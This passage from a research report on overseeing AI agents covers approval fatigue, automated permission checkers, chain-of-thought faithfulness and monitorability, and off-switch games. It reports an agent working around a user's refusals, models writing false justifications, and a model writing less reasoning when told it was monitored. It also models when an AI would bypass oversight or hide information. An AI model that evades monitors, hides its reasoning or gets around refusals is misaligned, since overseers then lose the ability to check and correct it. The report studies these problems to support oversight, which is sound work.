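Some of these measures are hard to apply to coding agents. The user who approves a command is nearly always the person who wants the task finished, so separating the roles would require a second programmer. Friction slows the work, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike it. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge performance.

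They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns a document for someone to assess, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. The available data don't suggest that experience alone will solve the problem. The Decoder, a news site, reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some may have switched from approving each step to supervising more loosely.

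One objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that tools can't cure tiredness and that explanations can mislead. The browser-agent experiments support the point about explanations. The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet achieved this, and that human feedback can't be relied on to achieve it if the people giving it have stopped paying attention.

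### Leaving routine checks to software

The opposing view is that people should stop approving routine actions, because software doesn't get tired and human attention is better spent on the plan and on the few steps that can't be undone. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and want to reserve human attention for decisions that need it. The two sides differ mainly over whether people who are spared the routine work will still be capable of making those decisions.

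Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, of which 20 are dangerous. Someone who approves each one would see a dangerous command about once in 500 prompts. A checker with the error rates in Anthropic's engineering article would block about 17 of the dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones. If a person reviewed only those 57, three in ten would be dangerous, and close reading would be worth the effort. The checker would still miss about three dangerous commands, so this arrangement also needs backups and limits on what the agent can access.

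A checker may also miss the same problems as the agent, especially if the same company trained both. The checker in Anthropic's engineering article was itself a Claude model. To keep the agent's explanations from swaying it towards a bad decision, Anthropic shows it only the user's messages and the agent's actions. When the company included the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the checker was worse at recognising overreach. Leaving out the explanations prevents one kind of shared error, but a checker that fails to recognise why a command is dangerous may still approve it. Yan cites a separate test in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the user's request was ambiguous.

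Companies are moving towards automated approval. By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Increasingly, the practical question is which actions a person should still approve.

Whether someone can undo an action is a good criterion for approving it, and developers already use it. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners consider what could go wrong and whether they could recover, and suggest that permission prompts show both. The same delete command is riskier when the file has no backup. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

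People also need a way to stop an agent from working around a refusal. One of Salerno's interviewees turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had respected the limit or worked around it. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate controls for refusing one action and for ruling out a whole approach. A user could then forbid an agent to read one password file, or forbid anything that requires the password.

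## Reading a language model's written reasoning

A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out as it works. The model writes it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. The model can therefore write down an intermediate result and use it later, as a person does when working through a long multiplication on paper.

A model's written reasoning is attractive to an overseer because it may show why the model acted as well as what it did. If a coding agent writes that it can't fix a bug and will change the test instead, the reader doesn't have to guess its motive. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

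A chain of thought may leave out or misstate how the model reached its answer. Each token comes from a large internal calculation that the reader does not see. A model can settle on an answer inside that calculation and write the reasons afterwards, or use a clue without mentioning it. Training does little to prevent this. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) notes that prominent published training methods mostly reward correct final answers, not valid steps.

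An overseer needs to know whether a model's written reasoning is faithful (that is, reflects what determined the answer), whether a person can follow it, and whether reading it improves that person's judgement. Faithful reasoning could still be too long and tangled to follow, and the model could invent an explanation that is easy to follow.

### Is the text faithful?

Researchers can test faithfulness by giving a model a hint and checking whether its written reasoning mentions the hint when the model uses it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes one such experiment, which Anthropic published in April 2025. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In a related experiment, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The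 models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava challenged this way of measuring faithfulness in July 2026, showing that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. This is a fair criticism of the percentages, but if the hint was a leaked answer key, an overseer still needs to know about it, however well the other steps reflect the calculation.

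Puduppully and colleagues studied something easier to check, which is whether the written steps are a valid route to the answer. They trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems, for which a program can check every step against the problem. The training problems needed up to 15 operations and the test problems up to 23:

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with invalid steps |
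|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

About half of the invalid traces on the hardest problems had no error that a reader could find without going back to the problem. In one sample problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ. The correct way to count the organs in one manatee is to add the 21 glands to the 18 other organs. A trace that added the 21 manatees to the 18 organs would get the same total, with correct arithmetic, but the step would make no sense.

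The researchers also trained models on damaged traces. When about a fifth of the tokens were scrambled, the models' accuracy hardly changed, although none of the traces the models wrote passed the check. With 29% scrambled, a model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no steps. Written steps can therefore help a model calculate even when they are partly gibberish to a reader.

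These results concern the validity of the traces, not their faithfulness. An invalid trace could accurately record a muddled calculation that happened to give the right answer. The models were also tiny compared with commercial ones. But although they were trained only on valid examples and there was no reason to expect deception, their traces became less reliable on problems harder than those they had trained on. An overseer who has found a model's reasoning sound on routine work shouldn't assume it will stay sound on unusual cases.

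### Can a person follow it?

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate reasoning about questions on the timing of events. Each person saw five examples of one kind of text: DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning, a summary of it in under 100 words, an explanation that another model wrote afterwards, or a short trace that a program had built from the relevant facts. These were some of the ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5:

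| Text shown | Could follow each step | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Later explanation | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Program's verified trace | 4.84 | 2.31 |

The raw reasoning was the hardest to read, but when the researchers trained four smaller models on each kind of text, it gave the best results in three of them. The verified traces did worse than the summaries and explanations. A company that optimises its model's reasoning for performance may therefore end up with text that people struggle to read.

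Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use chains of thought to improve models and should write separate explanations for users. Separate explanations would be easier to read, but the study's participants only rated the text, and nobody tested whether they could find a mistake in it. An explanation written later is also one step further from the calculation that produced the answer than the chain of thought is.

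Experienced users have similar complaints about raw reasoning. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine of them to look for errors in a sample before designing a tool to help with such text. Many found it long and repetitive. Several could not connect conclusions to their premises because the model kept going back to revise earlier steps.

### How readers miss a planted error

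Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice bad reasoning. They showed each of 800 online workers one picture of a social situation, with a short description, a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was clean. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail.

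To create an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap. Here is an invented example of the procedure:

| Version | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Clean | A woman takes a loaf from a crate behind a bakery. A note on the crate offers the bread to anyone who wants it. Taking what the owner has given away is not stealing. Her action is acceptable. |
| Omission | A woman takes a loaf from a crate behind a bakery. Taking what the owner has given away is not stealing. Her action is acceptable. |

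The shorter version omits that the bakery gave the bread away. Every sentence still sounds plausible, so the reader has nothing on the page to object to, as they would with a contradiction or an invented detail. To catch the omission, the reader has to ask what the rule about stealing depends on, then notice that the text doesn't include it.

The participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error. The share who said yes depended on the kind of error and also on whether the verdict matched the standard answer:

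| Reasoning | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 16% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 39% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 69% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 66% |

People missed about 60% of omissions, the most common fault in models' unaltered reasoning. Some of these misses may be harmless. Park and colleagues point out that readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. In the bakery example, someone who had seen the note in the picture could fill in the missing step without noticing its absence.

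A wrong verdict made people report more errors of every kind, including errors in reasoning that had none. Their sensitivity (d′), calculated roughly from these percentages, was no higher than with a correct verdict, so they had become more suspicious but no better at telling flawed reasoning from clean. They seem to have judged the argument partly by its conclusion. This is reasonable up to a point, since an argument for a wrong conclusion is probably flawed, but it could lead overseers to scrutinize bad reasoning least when they welcome its conclusion.

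The tone of the reasoning also affected how often people reported an error. They did so in 50% of cases when the reasoning used words such as "perhaps", and in 41% when it used words such as "clearly", though their stated trust in the system hardly differed. These averages appear to include reasoning that had no errors, so confident wording may have prevented some false alarms as well as some correct reports.

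Park and colleagues also had AI models look for the errors. When they asked a checker only whether the reasoning contained an error, it caught 31% of omissions. When they gave it definitions of the three kinds of error, it caught 79%, and its false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. When they told it to look for missing premises, it caught 90%, but its false-alarm rate rose to 50%. A short list of possible errors might also help human readers, but the researchers didn't test this with their participants.

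### Does the format matter?

In Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, 50 people recruited from university classes compared six ways of laying out GPT-5's reasoning. The problems covered arithmetic, logic and factual questions. For the error-finding task, the researchers planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the traces. The three most popular formats gave these results:

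| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Doubted a correct trace | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step by step | 11 of 50 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 24 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 of 50 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 24 |
| List of smaller problems | 11 of 50 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 26 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain ones better. The evidence on false alarms is very weak, because the difference is only three responses. The gap in finding the faulty step is larger, but the researchers planted the errors separately in each format and used only a few problems, so some errors may have been easier to see.

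In every format, over 90% of people suspected a problem when there was one, far more than in the experiment on moral verdicts. These traces averaged about four steps, and a reader could check a sum or compare a premise with the question. Moral reasoning gives readers less to check, and a real agent's reasoning can run to thousands of words.

Neither experiment measured whether people judge answers better with the reasoning than without it. The closest evidence comes from the radiologists who scored higher with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning but seemed no better at rejecting its errors.

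### Tools that search for errors

Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, a tool to make long reasoning easier to check. It divides the text into sentences and identifies the earlier statements each one depends on. It then compares factual claims with web sources and uses a logic program to test whether conclusions follow from their premises. A diagram shows how an error spreads to later steps.

Suppose someone asks a language model how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model writes that Hubble was launched in 1992, then subtracts 1992 from 2025. The subtraction is correct, so a reader who checks only whether each step follows from the last will accept the answer of 33 years. Hubble was actually launched in 1990, so the correct answer is 35, and the reader would have to check the launch date to catch the error.

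On 13 reasoning traces, the tool found an average of 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. If a trace had 100 checkable sentences and five errors, a tool with these rates would flag about 13 sentences, four of them correctly. A reader who checked only those 13 would have much less work than one who checked all 100, but would still have to reject nine false alarms and would miss one error. A simpler method, which asked GPT-5 about each sentence, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct.

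Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated it about 6 out of 7 for locating errors. The study had no comparison group using plain text, so the ratings don't show that the tool improved anyone's accuracy. One user did find that DeepSeek R1 had marked some recalled baseball statistics as uncertain and then treated them as established fact a few steps later, which a final answer would have hidden.

### Models write down less of their reasoning

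Chains of thought may also become less informative as models improve. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a report based partly on interviews with 25 experts. According to AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, current oversight methods mostly worked well but relied on features that might not last, such as models reasoning in text. The experts disagreed about whether developers would switch to models that reason entirely in their internal state.

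By December, AISI had found that models that still reason in text were becoming harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes.

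Models have also become better at controlling what their reasoning contains. In an OpenAI study described in Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, researchers told 13 models to change how they wrote their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. OpenAI called this good news, because a model that can't control its reasoning text probably can't use it to mislead a monitor.

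That reassurance did not last long. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time when its reasoning was of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra sometimes wrote much less when testers told it they were monitoring its reasoning. AISI found that recent models still struggled to keep specified content out of very long reasoning. Its tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this unprompted.

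A model's ability to hide something is not evidence that it is inclined to do so. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warning signs of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But as models become more capable of leaving things out of their chain of thought, a chain of thought with no signs of misbehaviour becomes weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

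OpenAI researchers studied models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra to find the causes of the decline. According to the Russian business site Инк, they linked it to the models' growing capability, but also to model design, training methods and efforts to save computing power. If growing capability is the main cause, the decline will be hard to avoid, because companies are unlikely to give up better models to keep reasoning visible.

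Earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one, so companies still have some choice about which to use. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing for each answer. A customer might reasonably pay for the extra computing in high-stakes work.

Training may also reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model to preserve information about its eventual output in its reasoning. The method doesn't reveal what a monitor looks for, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. It substantially restored the usefulness of reasoning that other training had degraded, and improved some models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

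Researchers can also look for signals in a model's internal activity. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested whether monitors could tell that a model had relied on a hint. The monitors' success depended more on the task and on how much access they had to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in text. Monitoring might therefore still be possible when a model's reasoning is hidden. But an ordinary operator can't read a model's internal activity and would have to trust a specialist's tool to interpret it.

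### What to show an operator

If an AI agent proposes to refund a customer 300 euros for a late parcel, the company could show its employee the agent's full reasoning, a summary of it, or the evidence for the refund.

The full reasoning might be 80 sentences long. It could show that the agent guessed the delivery date, just as DeepSeek R1's reasoning showed its doubt about the baseball statistics. But an employee with 100 refunds to approve won't read it every time, and may not notice a missing step when they do. Full reasoning is more useful to someone investigating a mistake, who has time and knows what went wrong, so the company should keep it even if it doesn't normally display it.

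A summary might say, "The parcel was nine days late, so the customer is due a refund." The employee can read this in seconds, but it could leave out the fact that the agent guessed the date. If a second model writes the summary, it can also add errors. A good summary would include the doubts and assumptions expressed in the agent's reasoning, even if that made it sound less confident. Linking the summary to the full record is convenient, but people caught no more wrong answers when researchers did something similar for a browser agent.

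The evidence would be the courier's delivery record and the relevant line of the refund policy. The employee can compare them with the proposal in under a minute, and the check works whether or not the agent's reasoning is faithful. Showing this kind of evidence is the best default for routine approvals. Similarly, a short reason helped operators in the first convoy experiment because they could compare it with the commander's messages.

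An agent that chooses its own evidence can leave something out, such as a refund the customer has already received. The company's software should therefore fetch the same records for every case, including past refunds. Records can't settle some decisions, such as whether a business plan is wise. For these, the overseer has to assess the argument and would do well to write down their own view first.

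Companies can also give the full reasoning to an automated monitor. This usually seems worthwhile, but the reasoning can mislead a machine too. In one AISI simulation described by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not say how many cases this involved or why the monitor did worse. In other tests, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions did not. A cautious arrangement would be to check the actions separately and use the reasoning only to add warnings, so that a persuasive explanation could not cancel one. This would produce more false alarms.

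## A shutdown game in which the AI knows more than the human

A person can stop an AI system only if the system doesn't prevent it. Today's coding agents ask for approval because their developers built them to, but a more capable agent might find that bypassing its overseer is the most reliable way to finish a task. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell says, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and others have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, to work out when an AI that shares a person's goals would let that person switch it off.

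### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the basic model. An AI is considering one action and doesn't know whether the action would benefit the human it serves. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The human knows how good the action is. Both receive the same payoff, which is zero if the action doesn't happen.

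Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

| The AI's choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let a perfectly informed human decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Deferring is best because the human blocks the action only when it is harmful. A power cut would not have the same value because it would stop good and harmful actions alike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI never loses by deferring to a human who always chooses correctly, and that it gains whenever the action could be either good or harmful.

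Real overseers make mistakes. If the human judges correctly with probability p, they allow a good action with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × p × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − p) × 10 = 10p − 4,

which beats acting at once only if p is above 0.6. That threshold equals the AI's own confidence that the action is good, and this is no coincidence. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, an AI that leans towards acting should defer only to someone who is right more often than it expects to be. An AI that was 95% sure would need a human who was right more than 95% of the time. But if the bad outcome cost 100 instead of 10, the same AI would gain by deferring to anyone who was right more than about 66% of the time.

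This is the same calculation that decides whether a human reviewer is worth having, but here the AI makes it. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, an agent that was wrong as often as RoboLeader should defer to the operators in the convoy experiments, but one that was wrong once in 100 proposals should not. Poor oversight therefore gives even a helpful AI a reason to bypass it. People would sometimes want the AI to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

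A designer could make an AI defer more by making it less sure of what people want, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that too much uncertainty would make the AI too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. The incentive to defer also shrinks as the AI learns. If it can learn what the human wants without relying on the off switch, it might even disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

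### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes the human knows everything that matters, which is unrealistic when the AI has read a million lines of code that the human hasn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side see only part of the situation. They find that the AI should sometimes act without asking, even though both sides still share the same payoff and the human is still perfectly rational.

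In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only they know which. The AI has a script that works on only one of the two versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the script has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| Human's system | Legacy script (for 1.0) | Modern script (for 2.0) |
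|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person learns nothing from a request about which script the AI has. A person with version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 and refuses. A person with version 2.0 faces an average payoff of +2 and approves. The script therefore runs only in the bottom row, and the average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

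The pair does better if the AI runs the legacy script without asking and asks only about the modern one. The legacy script gains 3 or loses 1. With the modern script, the person on version 1.0 refuses and avoids the crash, for a payoff of 0, while the person on version 2.0 approves and gains 5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, and no other combination of strategies does as well.

"Avoiding shutdown" here only means running a script without permission, but the mathematics would be the same for an action with far greater consequences. Garber and colleagues also warn that a strategy with the highest payoff isn't always desirable, because the payoffs may leave out things the human cares about. The payoffs in the table, for example, don't include any value the human places on being asked.

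The problem in this example arises because the AI and the human cannot communicate. If the AI could say "legacy" or "modern", the human would approve only the two good combinations, and the average would rise to 2. It would work just as well for the human to tell the AI the version number and let it decide. Garber and colleagues prove in general that if one side knows everything the other knows, or can learn it through messages, that side can make every decision without any loss.

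### Better information, fewer requests

It would be natural to expect an AI to defer more as the human learns more. A variation on the file example shows that it may defer less. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of script:

| Human's system | Type A script | Type B script |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
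| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human can see only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2. The best arrangement is for the AI to always ask and the human to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1.

Then the human learns the full version number. Their best rule is now to refuse on 1.0 and approve on 1.1 and 2.0. This works perfectly for type B, so the AI should keep asking about type B. For type A, the same rule blocks a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and allows a loss of 2 on version 1.1. The AI does better to run type A without asking, which raises the average payoff to 4/3. If it still asked every time, the average would be 7/6.

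Keeping the AI ignorant doesn't solve the problem either, because an AI that knows less can ask the human less often. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a program. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks first when there are few or some. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few.

Letting an AI send messages can also make it defer less if it has too few messages to choose from. For example, an assistant might be able to label a request "legal risk" or "financial risk" but sometimes have a question about page layout. Without labels, all its requests look the same, so asking about layout does no harm. With only those two labels, it would have to mislabel its layout requests, and the user could no longer rely on either label. The assistant may then do better to settle layout questions alone. Adding a third label for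 layout would remove the problem.

Garber and colleagues prove that one extra message can turn an AI that always defers into one that hardly ever does. But extra information or messages never lower the best payoff the AI and the human can achieve together, because they can always ignore what they don't need. An organisation that counted how often its AI asked for help could therefore see the number fall and think oversight was failing, although results had improved. Each of these proofs needs only one example to show what can happen, and Garber and colleagues leave open whether such cases are common in practice.

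The guarantee about payoffs also requires the human to consider why the AI is asking. In an example from Garber and colleagues, someone who ignores this earns 1/3 on average with exact information and 1/2 with rougher information. The exact information leads them to refuse an action that is bad on average, even though the AI could have filtered out the bad cases, while the rougher information leads them to approve it and let the AI filter. An AI that could choose what to show this person would have a reason to show less.

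### When a helpful assistant hides something

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask when an AI with the same goals as its user would limit what the user sees. They define an interfering action as one that leaves the user with less information than another action with otherwise the same effects.

One reason for the AI to interfere is to pass on something it knows. Suppose a programmer asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a program for running calculations on graphics chips. Only some versions work with her other software. The AI knows which ones, but in this game it cannot tell her. Its best strategy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that whatever she picks will work.

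A programmer who doesn't know why the list is short learns less from it than from the full list. But if she knows the AI's rule, she can infer from the short list that every version on it is compatible, which she couldn't infer from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for the AI's whole strategy, assuming that the human knows the strategy. They prove that every game of this kind has at least one best pair of strategies without interference in this broader sense. Roughly, if the AI switches to a strategy that reveals more, the human can always act as if they had seen less, so the outcome need not be worse.

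The theorem is less reassuring than it may sound, because the best strategy without interference can require the human to behave very oddly. Suppose a user has to choose between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. It would help the AI to know whether she prefers machines with graphics chips, because it will have to choose for her later. It could disguise one of the two as a graphics machine and see which she picks. Without the disguise, she could still reveal her preference by choosing the first computer if she likes graphics chips and the second if she doesn't, but nobody would do that without agreeing on the code beforehand. This disguise is more troubling than the shortened list, because the user makes a real choice based on a false description.

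Open communication removes both of these reasons to interfere, because the AI can say which versions are compatible and the user can say what she prefers. Emmons and colleagues caution that real communication takes time and that people and AI systems may misunderstand each other.

An AI might also withhold detail to prevent mistakes. In another example, a user chooses between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. The researchers assume that people make more mistakes when the options seem closer in value. With the summary, the user always compares an expected 4 with 0, and earns about 3.93 on average. With the manual, she compares 1 with 0 half the time, and often chooses wrongly in those cases, so her average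 falls to about 3.86. The gain from withholding the values is tiny and depends on this model of human error, which the researchers did not test on people.

They ran a computer simulation of the trade-off. A simulated shopper chose among five products, each worth the sum of two qualities. The shopper could see one quality, and the AI could see the other for some of the products. The AI could hide products but not describe them. When the AI had no private information, every product it hid made the result worse. The more it knew, the more it helped to hide products, up to the point where hiding them discarded too much of what the shopper knew. When the shopper chose almost at random, the AI did best to hide all but one product, which amounts to making the choice for the shopper.

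Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. For the programmer, that might be a line under the list that reads "four incompatible versions hidden", with a button to show them. She would keep the benefit of the filter and could check whether it was right.

### A request that nobody reads as a warning

Someone who receives a request from an AI may also not realise what the request means. Tong (2026) illustrates this in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* with a warehouse robot that proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf is damaged, but its operator cannot see this. Only the operator knows how she weighs speed against safety.

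The model builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which an AI either acts or asks. There, the AI's incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned, not from uncertainty about what the human wants. Tong adds private information on both sides and makes each request cost 100, for the interruption. These are the other payoffs for an operator who cares about safety:

| | Sound shelf (70%) | Damaged shelf (30%) |
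|---|---|---|
| Robot goes ahead | +430 | −840 |
| Operator stops it | 0 | 0 |

The operator estimates the proposal's value at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. If she treats a request as routine, she will let the robot go ahead. The robot expects this, so asking would only lose 100. It pulls down a shelf it knows is damaged without asking, although it shares her goals completely.

The result changes if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found damage. The operator then learns from a request that going ahead would cause a loss of 840, and she stops the robot. The robot still has to consider how likely she is to want to stop, because some operators might not mind the damage. Asking is worthwhile if that probability times 840 exceeds 100, which requires a probability of only about 12%. How often shelves are damaged doesn't affect this decision, because the robot already knows that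 this shelf is damaged.

Requests lose this value if the robot makes too many. Suppose 10 of 1,000 retrievals are from damaged shelves, and the robot asks about all 10. If it also asks about 19 safe retrievals, approving all 29 requests would lose 230 in total, so the operator should stop them all. If it asks about 20 safe ones, approving all 30 would gain 200, so she should approve them all, including the 10 that will cause accidents. Approval fatigue in users of coding agents may be partly a rational response of this kind, because an agent that asks before nearly every command gives its user no reason to treat the next request as a warning.

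When the same hidden fault persists over repeated retrievals, the operator can learn about it from accidents. In Tong's example, 90% of retrievals from a damaged shelf end with a toppled stack or a dropped item, which never happens with a sound shelf, so a single accident proves the shelf is damaged. The robot can also teach her by asking, but in this version she understands a request only in time for the next round, so she ignores the first one and the harmful retrieval goes ahead. The robot accepts the loss from a wasted request to prevent later harm. Tong does not establish which way of teaching her involves the smaller loss, or how best to combine the two.

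### Without shared goals

In the off-switch games of Hadfield-Menell and Garber, asking the human carries no penalty. In the worked example with a perfectly informed human, deferring gains 4 over acting at once, so the advantage would disappear if the delay or annoyance of a request lowered the payoff by more than 4. The players in Garber's game also know its rules and find the best pair of strategies, though that pair can be very hard to compute, even for a machine.

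The most important assumption is that the human and the AI want the same thing. Suppose the AI in the worked example receives a private bonus, k, whenever the action goes ahead. Acting at once is now worth 2 + k to it. Deferring to a perfectly informed human is worth 6 + 0.6k, because the human allows the action 60% of the time. The AI still prefers to defer as long as k is below 10. With a human who is right 80% of the time, the limit falls to about 4.5. A slight difference in goals therefore need not make an AI resist its overseer, but the difference has to be smaller if the overseer is fallible. An AI that cared only about its bonus would always act, however unsure it was about what the human wanted.

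The results about information also depend on the human and the AI sharing the same goals. If their goals differ, the AI may send false messages, so giving it more ways to communicate no longer guarantees a better outcome. Emmons and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when players' interests compete, sharing information with all of them can leave every player worse off. In Tong's warehouse, a robot that valued only speed would never ask. An operator who expected it to report damage would take its silence as evidence that the shelf was sound.

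Another of Emmons's examples shows how an AI's goal determines what it reveals. An AI is about to install software on a machine that does not record errors, and the installation has a 50% chance of success. The human's next experiment will gain 1 if the installation works and lose 2 if it fails. Without a record, running the experiment loses 0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it. With a record, they run it only after a success, and the average payoff is 0.5. An AI that shares the human's goal will therefore turn on error recording before it starts. But developers commonly train AI systems on people's ratings of their work, and earlier research found that this can reward an AI for hiding error messages, because work with no visible errors gets better ratings. If the AI pursues ratings, choosing what to show becomes a problem of strategic persuasion, in which one party selects information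 to influence another whose aims differ.

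## Persuasion experiments and the less informed human

A party can steer its audience without lying if it controls which facts come to light. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the standard mathematical account of this. "Bayesian" means the audience updates its beliefs correctly by the rules of probability, so the result doesn't depend on anyone being gullible.

### The prosecutor and the judge

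In their example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows which investigation he chose.

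With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that makes mistakes in only one direction. Suppose it gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for a share x of the innocent ones. After that result, the probability of guilt is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

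This is at least 0.5 as long as x is no more than 3/7. If the prosecutor goes exactly that far, these are the results for 100 defendants:

| | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

The judge convicts all 60 defendants in the first column, although she knows that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She gains nothing from the investigation, because she is right in 70 of 100 cases, as she would have been if she had acquitted everyone.

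In general, if the judge initially puts the probability of guilt at p and convicts only at a higher threshold t, the prosecutor can secure convictions in at most p / t of cases, because the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to p. The prosecutor therefore does best to leave the judge certain of innocence in some cases and only just willing to convict in the rest.

Surprisingly, the formula also implies that the judge would learn less from the investigation if her view were closer to the prosecutor's. If she convicted at a 40% probability of guilt, he could get convictions in 75% of cases with an investigation that wrongly implicated 45 of the 70 innocent people.

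### How the judge could resist

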